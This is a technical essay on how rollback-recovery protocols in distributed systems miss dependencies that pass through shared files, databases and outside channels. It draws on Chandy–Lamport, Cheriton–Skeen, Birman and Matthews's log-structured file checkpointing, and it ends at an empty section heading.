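# Hidden channels in rollback recovery: shared files, databases and external services

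## How rollback follows messages, and what it misses

Rollback recovery lets a long computation survive failures. Participating programs save copies of their state from time to time. After a crash, the system returns the failed program to a saved copy and resumes it from there, so the computation loses minutes of work instead of days. Computer scientists have studied the method since the 1970s, mainly for scientific computing and telecommunications. It is fairly simple with one program on one machine. In a distributed system, where several programs on separate machines share a task, a program that goes back an hour may leave the others holding results from the hour it has lost. The system then has to work out which other programs must go back.

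The usual rollback protocols rely on a record of messages. That is enough as long as messages are the only way one program can affect another. But programs also share files, databases and outside services, and a protocol that leaves these out of its record can restore a combination of states that no run of the system could have produced.

### Why the receiver goes back too

A *process* is a running program with its own memory. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of state that a process can later return to. It is kept on stable storage, typically a disk, which survives the failures the system is meant to tolerate. *Rollback* returns a process to a checkpoint and discards what it has done since.

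*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002), the standard overview of the field, explains the central rule with a single message. Suppose a process sends a message and then rolls back to a point before it sent it. The receiver has not failed, but its memory now reflects a message that nobody has sent, which cannot happen in any correct run. So the receiver must roll back to a point before it received the message. If it has since sent messages of its own, their receivers must roll back as well, and this can continue back to the start of the computation, which is known as the domino effect.

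A *dependency* is the relation between a state and an earlier event that may have influenced it. An *orphan* is a state, file or decision that depends on an event the rollback has erased, so the receiver above is an orphan until it rolls back too. Recovery aims to restore a *consistent global state*, a set of saved states in which every recorded effect has its cause recorded too. The system need not have passed through the restored state, as long as a correct run could have reached it. A recorded cause without its effect is harmless, because a message that has been sent but not yet received is still in transit.

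*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gave the idea its classic form. In its example, two processes pass a single token back and forth. An observer records the first process while it holds the token, then records the connection after the process has sent the token and while it is still in transit. The combined records show two tokens in a system that can only contain one. Consistency requires *n* ≥ *m*, where *n* is the number of messages the sender had sent along a connection when its state was recorded, and *m* is the number the receiver had received when its own state was recorded. Chandy and Lamport assume that processes share neither clocks nor memory, and that a process can record its own state and its own messages; "it can record nothing else".

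To apply the rule after a crash, the system needs a record of which messages each process received and which process sent them. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a technique that Bhargava and Lian published in 1988 for processes that take checkpoints independently of one another. Each process numbers its checkpoints, and interval *x* is the work it does between checkpoints *x* − 1 and *x*. When process *i* sends a message during interval *x*, it attaches the pair (*i*, *x*). A process that receives the message during its own interval *y* records that *y* depends on interval *x* of process *i*, and saves this record with its next checkpoint.

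After a failure, the recovering process collects every process's notes and draws a graph. The nodes are the checkpoints, with each process's current state as its last node. An arrow runs from (*i*, *x*) to (*j*, *y*) for every message sent in the first interval and received in the second, and from each checkpoint to the next one of the same process. The recovering process marks the states that the failure destroyed, then every node reachable from them along the arrows. Each process restarts from its last unmarked node. If its current state is unmarked, it continues without rolling back.

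For messages, the method errs on the safe side. As Babaoğlu and Marzullo (1993) point out in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*, an arrow from one event to another usually means only that the first *may* have influenced the second. A process can receive a message, ignore it, and still have to roll back because of it. Such a *false dependency*, recorded where no real influence occurred, wastes work but leaves the result correct. When influence travels by any other route, the method can miss a real dependency and fail to roll back a process that needs it, which can leave the result incorrect.

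### A price in a shared file

Suppose process P calculates the price a firm will pay for a part, and process Q orders the part. P's pricing rule depends on the time, so repeating the calculation later in the day can give a different price. For now, Q's order exists only in Q's memory.

| Time | P | Price file, if nobody repairs it | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes a checkpoint | 90 | |
| 2 | | 90 | takes a checkpoint |
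| 3 | writes 120 | 120 | |
| 4 | | 120 | reads 120, places an order |
| 5 | fails, returns to its state at 1 | 120 | |
| 7 | second run writes 100 | 100 | |

If P had sent the price in a message, the protocol would have handled the failure well. P takes its checkpoint number 1 at time 1, so by time 3 it is in interval 2 and its message carries the pair (P, 2). Q, also in its second interval, records that (Q, 2) depends on (P, 2). When P fails, the graph links P's lost interval directly to Q's current state. Q returns to its checkpoint at time 2, the order disappears from its memory, and Q later receives the price of 100.

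With the file, Q reads a few bytes from the disk with no pair attached, so it records no dependency on any other process. The only arrow into Q's current state comes from Q's own earlier checkpoint, and no path leads there from P. The protocol therefore rolls P back to 1 and leaves Q in its current state. This is consistent by the counting test, since P sent Q no messages and Q received none. But Q now holds an order at 120, and no process wrote 120 in the restored history.

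Here the file is a *hidden channel*, a path that the recovery protocol does not record and through which one process affects another. Babaoğlu and Marzullo use the phrase for paths outside the computing system and limit their conclusions to closed systems, which have no such paths. A shared file is inside the system, often on the same machine as its readers, but a protocol that records only messages does not record reads and writes to the file.

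Instead of taking checkpoints separately, P and Q can use coordinated checkpointing, in which the processes save their states together and all restart from the same set. Elnozahy and colleagues judge this the better technique on balance, but whether it helps with the file depends on how the processes coordinate. In Chandy and Lamport's algorithm, P saves its state and sends a special message, called a marker, down each of its connections. Q saves its own state when the marker arrives, before it accepts any later message from P. But Q can read what P wrote to the file after its checkpoint before the marker arrives. If P saves its state at 1 and the marker reaches Q only after 4, the pair of checkpoints combines a P that has not yet set a price with a Q that has already ordered at 120. This inconsistent pair is then saved on disk as a recovery point, so rolling both processes back to it will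 not help.

A simpler but slower scheme stops every process until all have saved their states. P then could not have written anything between its own checkpoint and Q's, so the two saved states would agree, but the file would still contain 120 after the rollback.

### What to do with the file

The simplest kind of checkpoint copies a process's memory but not the disk. The *recovery boundary* separates the state that a checkpoint restores from the state it leaves unchanged. The price file is outside this boundary, so the recovery's designer must decide separately what should happen to it.

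The easiest course is to leave the file alone. From time 5 to time 7 it is then an orphan, because it holds a price from erased work. Anyone who reads it at 6 acts on 120 and becomes an orphan too. At 7 P overwrites the price with 100 and the file is correct again, but Q still has an order that matches neither P nor the file. If P's second run instead takes a different branch and sets no price, 120 stays in the file indefinitely.

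Suppose instead that the system kept a copy of the file from time 1 and restores it along with P. The file returns to 90, which agrees with P's memory, but Q is an orphan. Q was an orphan in the first case too, but comparing its order with the file at time 6 would have shown the same number in both. Restoring the file doesn't repair Q. To do that, the system would have to know that Q had read the file, and its record doesn't include that read.

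A cruder remedy is to restore the whole file system to its state at time 1, which doesn't require knowing which files P touched. But if a third process, R, saved a report to a different file at time 4, the restore erases that report, even though R never read the price or exchanged a message with P or Q. R's memory still records the report as saved, so the recovery has created a new inconsistency. Q also still has its order. Rolling every process back to time 1 along with the disk would make the states agree, but this treats the entire system as dependent on P, and R loses work that had nothing to do with the price.

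Sometimes no harm follows, whatever the designer chooses. The leftover 120 matters only if somebody reads it before P replaces it. If Q had not looked at the file until 8, it would have found 100 and ordered at that price. P's second run is also harmless if it writes the same value as the first, no other process has changed the file in between, and P overwrites the old price. A program that instead adds a line to the end of the file would leave two identical lines.

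Some protocols make the second run repeat the first. They log every event whose outcome the program's own state does not determine, such as the arrival of a message or a reading of the clock, and replay these events in the same order during recovery. The strictest version, pessimistic logging, saves each event to stable storage before the event can affect the computation. It would save P's clock reading before P used it to compute a price, so the second run would write 120 again and Q's order would be sound, even though the protocol had no record of Q.

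That protection is easy to lose. Saving every event at once is slow, and Elnozahy and colleagues describe a relaxed version in which a process may put off saving an event until it next communicates with another process or with the outside. The condition that this version maintains is, for every event *e*,

¬Stable(*e*) ⇒ |Depend(*e*)| ≤ 1

where Stable(*e*) means that the log entry for *e* is on stable storage and Depend(*e*) is the set of processes whose state depends on *e*. In words, at most one process may depend on an event that is not yet safe. The protocol works out the set from messages. Writing to a file does not count as communicating, so P writes 120 with its clock reading still unsaved, and the protocol counts one dependent process, P itself. There are really two. P crashes, the clock reading goes with it, and the second run writes 100.

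### What the standard model leaves out

These omissions follow from assumptions that the survey states plainly. Its system consists of a fixed number of processes that "communicate only through messages". A process that fails stops and loses whatever was in its memory, rather than continuing to run and producing wrong answers. The network never splits into parts that cannot reach each other, though protocols differ on whether it may lose or reorder messages.

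The survey also excludes distributed shared memory, in which software lets processes on separate machines read and write what looks like a common memory, so that one process can influence another without the program sending anything. It excludes transactions too, which are groups of operations that a database carries out completely or not at all, and which are the ordinary means of protecting shared data. It also leaves out real-time systems, debugging, and failures in which a process misbehaves instead of stopping.

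The chapter on implementation discusses files and shared memory, but mostly as a problem for the recovering process. A process that restarts on another machine may need files from the old machine's disk, so the survey suggests restarting it on the same machine or keeping all files on highly available servers. Both measures ensure that P finds its file, but they don't identify which other processes have read it. For threads, which are parts of one program that run side by side in the same memory, the survey describes systems that log each use of a lock. It reports that this adds overhead to memory access, can produce very large logs, and may fail if a programmer forgets to take a lock.

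The model's restriction to messages may be less limiting than it looks. Babaoğlu and Marzullo observe that remote procedure calls, distributed transactions and distributed shared memory all consist, at a low enough level, of one process sending and another receiving. Reading a file from a server is then an exchange of messages too, and a protocol could treat the server, or even the file, as one more process. This requires the recovery system to have access to those low-level messages, and the server to keep checkpoints and roll back when the graph requires it. If the file is on a local disk, a read is a call to the operating system, and there is no message to carry the pair.

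The restriction suited the programs the survey addressed, which were mostly long scientific calculations. Assuming the same guarantee for programs that share files is dangerous, because the protocol does not report when the guarantee no longer holds.

### The outside world and output commit

Rollback cannot undo some effects, such as printing a character or dispensing cash. The *outside world* is everything beyond the recovery boundary that cannot be rolled back. Elnozahy and colleagues represent it as a special process that exchanges messages with the others but never fails, keeps no state and takes no part in recovery.

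Because the outside world cannot roll back, a system must make sure before it releases an output that it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. This rule is called *output commit*. The outside world may also be unable to repeat an input, so systems commonly save each input to stable storage before the program uses it.

The length of this wait depends on the recovery method. The survey lists output commit as not possible with independent checkpoints and no log. Coordinated checkpointing requires a new global checkpoint before each release. Optimistic logging, which saves events in the background, also needs several machines to confirm that their logs are safe. A process can decide alone to release output under pessimistic logging, and also under causal logging, where messages carry copies of the unsaved log entries they depend on. Elnozahy and colleagues argue that quick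 output is now the main reason to keep logs.

This rule can also fail when there is a hidden channel. Suppose that Q's order goes to a supplier, and that the system uses Koo and Toueg's form of coordinated checkpointing, which includes only the processes that have communicated with the initiator, directly or through others, since the last checkpoint. Q asks for a checkpoint so that it can release the order. Q has exchanged no messages with P, so P does not take part, and its latest checkpoint is still the one from time 1. Q saves its own state, and the order is sent. P then fails and returns to its state at time 1. According to its own record, the system followed the output commit rule, but the supplier now has an order at a price that, after the rollback, no process has set.

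The protocol that has fewer processes save their state leaves out P. If every process had taken part, P would have saved its state after writing 120, and its later failure would not have erased the price.

A designer could also treat the file as part of the outside world. P would have to make its state recoverable before each write, and Q would have to save what it read as an input. This would handle the dependency that rollback misses, but it would force a save for every write to a shared file. It would also make no use of the fact that files, unlike banknotes, can be restored from an old copy.

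### Hidden channels and covert channels

Computer security uses a similar term, "covert channel", with a different meaning. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs a borrowed program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. He used "covert channels" for paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the machine's load, which the owner could watch and decode. He put files that one program writes and another reads in a separate class, storage channels. Later usage is wider and includes storage. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a *covert channel* entry, which describes two cooperating entities that transfer information in violation of a security policy, and a *covert storage channel* entry, which covers signalling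 through a storage location that one party writes and the other later reads.

The way P and Q communicate fits that last definition, but they are not conspiring, and the firm set up the price file so that Q could read it. A hidden channel can exist without anyone intending it, and using it need not break any policy. It is hidden only from the recovery protocol.

A security engineer tries to close a covert channel or, as Lampson suggests for customers who can accept some leakage, to limit how much it can carry. Recovery instead needs a record of which processes wrote the shared file and which read it afterwards. Limiting the channel's capacity does not help recovery, because a single bit read from a lock can decide whether Q places an order. One of Lampson's examples has a program send single bits in a similar way, by opening and closing a file that another program tests. Closing the channel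 is usually not an option either, because the processes need the file to do their work.

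## A factory database that carried unrecorded causes

In 1993, David Cheriton and Dale Skeen described this kind of gap in a factory whose control programs shared a database. Their paper, *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*, is part of a dispute about the order in which messages arrive. It does not cover what happens when a factory program returns to a checkpoint, but most of its argument also applies to rollback, because rollback protocols use the same record of messages that Cheriton and Skeen found incomplete.

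They were criticising software that delivers each message to a whole group of processes and controls the order of delivery. The best-known example was Isis, a toolkit that Kenneth Birman's group at Cornell University released in 1987. Under *causal ordering*, if one message happened before another, every process that receives both receives them in that order. Here, one message "happened before" another only if some process sent or received the first before sending the second, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Other messages are concurrent and may arrive in any order. *Total ordering* also makes every process receive the concurrent messages in the same order.

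### Start lot A, stop lot A

The factory runs two instances of a shop-floor control program that share one database. Instance 1 receives a request to start processing lot A, and shortly afterwards instance 2 receives a request to stop it. Each instance handles its request, updates the database and broadcasts the result. The database receives the start before the stop, so its final entry for the lot is "stopped". Client B receives the broadcasts in the opposite order and concludes that lot A is running.

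The ordering software has worked as designed. The two requests are connected only through the database, which the instances access outside the ordering software, so the software treats the broadcasts as concurrent. Total ordering would not help, because it guarantees only that all clients receive the broadcasts in the same order, which may be the wrong one.

In Cheriton and Skeen's second example, the channel is a fire. A process that controls a furnace detects a fire and broadcasts a warning. The fire goes out, and a separate monitoring program broadcasts "fire out". Then a second fire starts, and the first process broadcasts another warning. A third process receives "fire out" last, so it concludes that the furnace is safe. A reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) called this example contrived in MIT CSAIL's *Cheriton and Skeen* (2013). Still, it differs from the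 database example in that an engineer could in principle route the requests and replies between the instances and the database through the ordering software, but could not do this with a fire.

The third channel is memory that two threads of one process share. Thread 1 updates the memory first, but the scheduler delays it, so thread 2 sends its broadcast first. Because both broadcasts come from the same process, the software treats the first one sent as the earlier event and delivers the pair in the wrong order everywhere, which is worse than recording no order between them. Birman (1993), in the newsgroup post *Re: More about Causality*, confirmed that Isis ordered messages by process and had no plans to order them by task within a process. Cheriton and Skeen thought that making threads exchange messages instead would slow servers down too much. This case is usually milder for rollback,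 because a checkpoint of a process normally includes all its threads, so they roll back together.

### Lamport's telephone call

Cheriton and Skeen cite Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), which defined happens-before, when they write of an external or "hidden" communication channel. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on a different computer. The system may order the second request before the first because the call connecting them took place outside the system.

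Lamport proposed two solutions. The first is for the person who made the first request to tell the friend what number the system gave it, so that the friend can ask for a higher one. This works, but it makes the users responsible for keeping the requests in order. The second is to synchronise the computers' physical clocks so closely that the later request always gets the later time.

Cheriton and Skeen propose numbers for the database, and clock times on every message for furnaces and other physical equipment. Clock times would be precise enough because computers could already keep time to within a millisecond, and most events in such systems take tens of milliseconds or more. With clock times, the third process would have detected that the second fire warning was newer than "fire out".

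### The same gap in a rollback

Cheriton and Skeen warn that a hidden channel can make the result wrong if a system relies on ordered messages to find a consistent global state. Yet for failure recovery they point to a checkpointing protocol that Elnozahy, Johnson and Zwaenepoel published in 1992. That protocol coordinates checkpoints through numbers attached to messages, so it also misses causes that pass through the database.

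Suppose instance 1 takes a checkpoint, accepts a request to start lot A, and stores "started" in the database. Instance 2 reads the entry, concludes that lot A is running and can be stopped, and stores "stopped". Instance 1 then crashes before broadcasting anything and returns to its checkpoint. A protocol that uses recorded messages to determine which instances must roll back will leave instance 2 alone, because no recorded message connects the two. Instance 2 therefore keeps its decision to stop a lot that was never started in the restored history.

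The price file in the earlier example led to an orphaned order in the same way. Here, recovery can also do new damage. If the system saved the start request as an input, instance 1 processes it again and overwrites "stopped" with "started". A machine then resumes work on lot A, which the operator had stopped.

One remedy is to treat the database as another process, like the file server mentioned earlier. The graph would then lead through it to instance 2, which would roll back. This would not fix the original problem with the broadcasts, however. The software can put "start" before "stop" only if a chain of messages leads from the "start" broadcast to instance 2. Instance 1 sends that broadcast after its write, and nothing leads from it to instance 2, so the two broadcasts are still concurrent.

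The remedy also creates many false dependencies. Every program that has received a reply from the database since instance 1's write must roll back, even if it asked only about lot B. To avoid that, the system needs a separate record for each lot.

### Version numbers and a count of rollbacks

Cheriton and Skeen propose keeping a version number in each lot's status record. Suppose the number rises by one with every update, and each broadcast includes it. Lot A is idle at version 6, instance 1's start creates version 7, and instance 2's stop creates version 8. If client B receives "stopped, 8" and then "started, 7", it keeps the higher version and correctly treats the lot as stopped. B can also tell that an update is missing when version 8 arrives right after version 6, which it could not tell from clock times.

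The version number also lets the database detect when a program is using an outdated copy. Suppose a scheduling program reads lot A at version 6 and tries to save a change based on that reading after the lot has reached version 8. The database compares the two numbers and rejects the change, so the program has to read the record again. A program that acts on its old copy without contacting the database gets no warning.

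Cheriton and Skeen, who had helped design more than 150 commercial trading floors, describe a further step they used there, which was to give each computed price a field with the identity and version of the price it came from. Recovery lacked this information in the price file example. If every order were recorded with the version it relied on, then after a rollback the system could search for orders based on an erased version. The search would still miss a decision that exists only in a program's memory, unless the program keeps the version number with it.

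According to Cheriton and Skeen, one advantage of version numbers is that a program can save the number in the same write as the data, so both survive a crash. With rollback this becomes a weakness, because restoring the record also restores its number. Suppose instance 1 starts lot A with 50 parts, and client B reads the record and orders packaging for 50. Instance 1 then fails, and recovery restores the record. By the time instance 1 starts the lot again, only 30 parts are available.

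| Step | Lot A in the database | Version only | Rollback count and version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | idle | 6 | (0, 6) |
| 2 | started with 50 parts, B reads the record | 7 | (0, 7) |
| 3 | recovery restores the record | 6 | (0, 6) |
| 4 | started with 30 parts | 7 | (1, 7) |

If B now compares versions, it finds version 7 in both its own copy and the database, so it keeps its order for 50. The database would also accept a change that B had calculated from the erased content.

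A second number, which counts the rollbacks, removes the ambiguity. B holds (0, 7) and the database holds (1, 7), so B can detect that its copy is out of date. In rollback recovery, such a count is called an incarnation number. The system must store it where a rollback cannot undo it, and increase it before the restored record accepts new writes. Otherwise the count would repeat, as the version did.

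A mismatch does not yet show that B is an orphan. Another program that read the lot at step 1 holds (0, 6), which also differs from (1, 7), but nothing it read has been erased. To tell the two apart, the system can keep a list of the versions to which it has rolled back. If *R* is the number of rollbacks so far and *b*ₖ is the version that rollback *k* restored, a copy with the label (*r*, *v*) belongs to the surviving history when

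*v* ≤ *b*ₖ for every *k* with *r* < *k* ≤ *R*

In the example, *R* = 1 and *b*₁ = 6. The copy (0, 6) passes, so its holder only needs to reread the record. The copy (0, 7) fails, so B has to reread the record and cancel its packaging. If instance 2 had stored its stop as version 8 before the rollback, (0, 8) would also fail, and instance 2 could discover that the restore had erased its work.

### Birman's reply

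The abstract of Birman's 1994 reply, *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism of Causal and Totally Ordered Communication*, calls their discussion "distorted and incomplete" and their treatment of Isis unfair. According to the summary on the Papers We Love site, Birman mainly objected that they had judged message ordering in isolation. Isis combined it with *virtual synchrony*, a model in which the members of a group also see failures and other membership changes in a consistent order. On this view, causal ordering is a baseline to which applications add stronger mechanisms where needed, and external channels do not invalidate it.

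This is a sound defence of what Isis guaranteed, which was an order among messages that its own record connected. Isis met that guarantee in the case of lot A, but client B still ends up with the wrong status.

Virtual synchrony has an operation named *flush* that can help B. According to Encyclopedia.pub, a programmer who uses early message delivery must call flush before dealing with persistent storage or outside clients. Flush makes the caller wait until its earlier messages have reached the whole group. If instance 1 broadcasts "start", calls flush and only then writes to the database, B has received "start" before instance 2 can read the new entry, so "stop" can no longer arrive first.

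This order of steps would also help rollback. If instance 2 belongs to the group, it receives a message from instance 1 before it reads the database, so the protocol records the dependency. The protection fails if instance 1 takes a checkpoint between the broadcast and the write, or if the reader is outside the group. This order also creates a risk that the database rejects an update instance 1 has already announced.

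All this depends on programmers remembering to call flush. Birman had made a similar complaint about version numbers before the dispute began. In a 1990 discussion of Isis, another participant suggested that a database should return a "ticket" for each update, which later processes would pass along. Birman (1990), in the newsgroup post *Re: Fast causal multicast*, agreed that this was feasible and noted that a group at MIT already advocated it. But he objected that programmers who do not realise they are calling a distributed service will not know they have a ticket to pass along, and that the tickets could be large. He concluded that the system has to keep track of causes either way.

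That is a strong argument against leaving version numbers to each application, especially for recovery, where one forgotten number can hide an orphan. Cheriton and Skeen partly answered it in practice, because general-purpose utilities maintained the dependency fields on their trading floors. It is still disputed whether the system should attach its record to messages or to data. For lot A, the data is the better place because the dependency arises there.

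The two sides also disagreed about overhead. Cheriton and Skeen argued that the memory needed for undelivered and unconfirmed messages would grow roughly with the square of the number of processes. MIT CSAIL noted that they gave no measurements. Birman, in *A History of the Virtual Synchrony Replication Model*, reports that causal multicast added a few bytes to each message and ran almost as fast as multicast with no guarantees. The New York Stock Exchange used Isis for more than a decade without a disruption to trading. But Birman writes that existing systems could handle perhaps 100 members in one group, and that larger groups tended to become unstable at high data rates. The criticism that causal multicast is slow therefore looks wrong for small groups, but the warning about scale has held up better.

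How much hidden channels matter in practice depends on how often programs communicate through shared data. Cheriton and Skeen thought many interactions, and perhaps most, went through shared resources or external channels. Birman's history describes large on-disk databases as important, but as one of the few applications that need stronger delivery guarantees than Isis gave by default. Neither gives a count. By 2013 the MIT group thought application developers had chosen performance over safety and dealt with inconsistencies in their own ways, perhaps sometimes by ignoring them.

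### Updates that escape before they are final

In a footnote, Cheriton and Skeen concede that hidden channels can defeat their own approach too. A database transaction normally hides its updates from other users until it commits, making the updates final, so nobody has read them if it fails before then. But an operator might see "started with 50 parts" on a screen while the transaction is still open and telephone the warehouse, which sends the parts before the transaction fails. A version check cannot catch this, because the warehouse never read the database.

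Cheriton and Skeen found that this hardly ever happens, because computers communicate so much faster than the channels outside them. A transaction that takes a few milliseconds commits or fails before anyone can pick up a telephone. They allow for exceptions after catastrophic failures and in very long transactions, such as those in design systems whose users accept some inconsistency to keep working. In these cases, people may have to resolve the conflicts themselves. The same would be true of a task that an AI agent works on for hours, if others can see its unfinished results.

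## Shared files and memory in checkpointed programs

Scientific programs that run for days often pass unfinished results to one another through files. *Files as first-class objects in fault-tolerant concurrent systems* (Matthews, 2004) gives examples whose data are too large for memory: models of an organism's metabolism, simulations of the large-scale structure of the universe, and estimates of the earth's magnetic field. Such programs work on one block of data at a time and keep the rest on disk, so a checkpoint that copies only memory misses much of the computation's state.

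Rollback can cause errors even in a program that runs alone. *CprFS*, by Xue, Chen and Zheng, describes a program that takes a checkpoint, reads a value from a file, calculates a new value and writes it over the old one. If the program then crashes and returns to its checkpoint, it reads the new value and applies the calculation a second time. When several processes share the file, the system also has to deal with any processes that read the new value before the crash.

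### Saving the name but not the contents

Libckpt, a checkpointing library for Unix, saved the names of a process's open files, their locations on disk and the position the process had reached in each. A restarted process could resume reading from the same place, but only if the files had stayed open and unchanged. Matthews points out that this in effect limited programs to a fixed set of read-only files. This restriction also removed the hidden channel, because processes cannot influence one another through files that none of them changes.

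Condor, a system for running long jobs on networked workstations, took a similar approach. HTCondor's *Components of a Process* lists the status of open files as part of a process's state, along with its memory and registers. Matthews reports that Condor had much the same restrictions as libckpt. Xue and colleagues describe a slightly looser rule that allowed programs to append to a file. Condor recorded the file's length when the program opened it and cut the file back during recovery.

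Cutting the file back prevents duplicate lines, but it doesn't help a process that has already read the removed lines. Xue and colleagues also point out that Condor and several other tools handled only files that were open at the checkpoint. If a program opened a file after one checkpoint, added a line and closed the file before the next, the tool had no record of the change. After a crash, the program added the line again.

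A different library with a similar name, libckp, went further. In *Checkpointing and Its Applications*, Wang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) treated all of a user's files as part of the process's state, so that a rollback could restore both together. They also saw a use for leaving some files out, which makes the set of files to restore a choice for each program. But a shared file does not belong to the state of any one process, so restoring it for one process changes it for all the others.

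### One undo stack for everyone

Wei and Ju's SCR algorithm, as Matthews describes it, allowed every kind of file operation. On each machine, a manager process handled all access to the file system. It answered reads immediately. Before making a change, it prepared an entry with the information needed to reverse that change. It then made the change and put the entry on a stack, called an *undo log*, in a single indivisible step.

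When a process overwrote 10 kilobytes, the entry held the file's name, the position and the old 10 kilobytes. When a process deleted a file, the entry held the entire file and a copy of the directory that had listed it. After a failure, the manager applied the entries from newest to oldest, so if two processes had written to the same place, it restored the value from before both writes.

All the processes sharing the file system took their checkpoints together, and the manager then emptied the stack. When one process failed, they all stopped, the manager restored the files, and they all restarted from their last joint checkpoint. The manager did not record which processes had read which files, but no orphan could survive among them because every possible reader had also rolled back.

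The drawback was that processes unconnected with the failed one lost their work too. SCR also worked only with coordinated checkpoints, so processes had to wait for one another even when nothing failed.

### A process for every file

In 1997, Alagar, Rajagopalan and Venkatesan proposed giving each file its own server process. They called the scheme AIPC, for "accessing files through IPC" (inter-process communication). To read or write a file, a process sends a message to the file's server, which replies with the data or makes the change. The server takes checkpoints like any other process, and each of its checkpoints includes a copy of the file.

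AIPC applies the general repair for a hidden channel, which is to treat the shared object as another process. Any influence that passes through the object, such as that of P's price on Q's order, is then a message that existing rollback protocols can track. AIPC works with coordinated checkpoints, independent checkpoints and message logging, and the same approach would work for a queue or a lock. However, every access must go through the server, because a program that opens the file directly brings back the hidden channel.

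Matthews identifies copying as the main source of overhead. At each checkpoint the server copies the whole file, even if a program has changed only one kilobyte of several gigabytes, and it cannot accept changes until the copy is complete. Alagar and colleagues suggested skipping unchanged files, saving only the changed parts, or copying in the background.

Treating reads as messages also creates false dependencies. If a process asks the server for data and then rolls back to a point before the request, the server has received a request that no process sent. By the usual rule, the server must then roll back too, and so must every process that has used the file since, even though the request did not change the file.

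### A file system that keeps its old versions

Matthews avoided the copying by using a *log-structured file system*, which Mendel Rosenblum had introduced around 1991 to make writing to disk faster. When a block changes, a log-structured system writes the new version to free space at the end of a log and leaves the old block in place, whereas an ordinary file system usually overwrites it.

Because the data has moved, the system also writes to the log a new copy of the index that locates the file's blocks. It then writes a new copy of the table that locates all the indexes, followed by a small record that points to the table. The system overwrites only one block, at a fixed place on the disk, which points to the newest of these records. An older record still leads to the old table, and through it to the old indexes and data. Matthews's prototype keeps a chain of such records, each of which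 gives access to a complete snapshot of the files. To restore a snapshot, the system makes its record current again.

When a process takes a checkpoint, it locks the file system, which then writes its latest changes and a new record to disk. The process saves its own memory and its list of open files, then releases the lock. No other process can change a file while the lock is held, so the saved process matches the saved files.

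The system must also work out how the surviving processes relate to the restored files. For this Matthews used *vector time*, a method that Mattern and Fidge had developed independently. Each process keeps a list of counters, with one entry for every process in the system. Its own entry counts its own events, and each of the other entries shows the latest event of another process that may have influenced it. Matthews gave the file system a list as well. If *V* is a process's list and *F* is the file system's, the rules are:

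- Before each file operation or checkpoint, the process adds 1 to its own entry in *V*.
- When it writes or takes a checkpoint, *F* becomes max(*F*, *V*).
- When it reads, *V* becomes max(*V*, *F*), and *F* does not change.

Here max takes the larger number in each position. One list is earlier than another if none of its entries is larger than the corresponding entry and at least one is smaller. Reading leaves *F* unchanged, so a reader that rolls back no longer appears to have influenced the file. This removes the false dependency that AIPC creates. Each process also logs the data it reads, because the data on disk may have changed before a recovery.

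### Three processes, one failure

Suppose processes A, B and C share the files x, y and z. Each process takes a checkpoint at the start, when all counters are zero. Each list gives the entries for A, B and C, in that order.

| Step | Event | Process's list | File system's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B writes 5 to x | B: [0, 1, 0] | [0, 1, 0] |
| 2 | C reads 5 from x | C: [0, 1, 1] | [0, 1, 0] |
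| 3 | C writes 10 to y | C: [0, 1, 2] | [0, 1, 2] |
| 4 | B writes 6 to x | B: [0, 2, 0] | [0, 2, 2] |
| 5 | A reads 6 from x | A: [1, 2, 2] | [0, 2, 2] |
| 6 | A takes a checkpoint | A: [2, 2, 2] | [2, 2, 2] |
| 7 | A writes 7 to x | A: [3, 2, 2] | [3, 2, 2] |
| 8 | C reads 7 from x | C: [3, 2, 3] | [3, 2, 2] |
| 9 | B creates z and writes 1 to it | B: [0, 3, 0] | [3, 3, 2] |

A then fails. B and C pause, and the system returns A and the files to step 6. File x holds 6 again, y holds 10, and z does not exist. B and C each return to their latest checkpoint before A's, which here is the one at the start. They then repeat their work using their logs until they reach an event that is not earlier than [2, 2, 2], the restored file system's list.

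C first repeats its read of x. The disk now holds 6, but C originally read 5, so it takes 5 from its log. Its write to y has the list [0, 1, 2], which is earlier than [2, 2, 2], so the snapshot already contains that write and the system skips it. C's next event has the list [3, 2, 3], whose first entry, 3, refers to A's erased write. C therefore stops using its log and reads x from the disk, where it finds 6 or whatever A has written in its second run. The 7 is now gone from both the file and C's memory.

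B's writes to x are also in the snapshot, so the system skips them. Its write to z is not, because the 3 in the middle position is larger than the file system's 2. B therefore creates z again. B had never used anything from A, but it had to roll back because restoring the snapshot erased z.

The file system has a single list for all its files, so this record is coarser than AIPC's. If B had read an unrelated file at step 9, it would still have received A's 3 from the file system's list. After the failure, B would have stopped using its log at that read and redone everything after it as new work.

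### Why the rollbacks end

Matthews proved that this design prevents the domino effect. Every process takes a checkpoint before it first uses a file, so it always has at least one checkpoint that does not depend on another process. After a failure, each surviving process rolls back once and repeats its work only up to the first event that could depend on something erased. It therefore creates no new orphans and does not cause any other process to roll back.

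The proof also needs a limit on how far back that one rollback can reach. If *C*ₖ,q is checkpoint *q* of process *k* and *T* gives its vector time, the system can delete the checkpoint once

for every process *l* ≠ *k* there are *r* and *s* such that *T*(*C*ₖ,q) < *T*(*C*ₖ,r) < *T*(*C*ₗ,s)

The condition means that process *k* has a newer checkpoint and every other process has taken a checkpoint that comes after that one. If any process then fails, *k* will not need to return to the old checkpoint. Every checkpoint eventually meets this condition as long as all processes keep taking checkpoints and updating their clocks.

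The limit is finite, but it can be long. In the example, B and C returned to the start because neither had taken a second checkpoint. A process that takes one checkpoint a day may have to repeat a day's work when another process fails.

The proof also assumes that a process that starts from the same state and receives the same file data will behave exactly as it did before. If C's value for y depended on the time of day, the system would still skip the second write, and the file and C's memory could hold different values for y unless C had also logged its clock reading.

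The design and its proofs cover messages between processes and several failures at once, but Matthews's prototype supported neither. The prototype also lacked the component that reclaims old blocks, so a long computation would eventually fill the disk.

A *lock* lets only one thread at a time use a shared object. If a thread failed while holding one, the threads waiting for the lock could never pause for recovery. Restoring the files would not have released the lock, because it was in memory, so Matthews added code that recorded which thread held each lock and released it after a failure.

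### Sorting two megabytes

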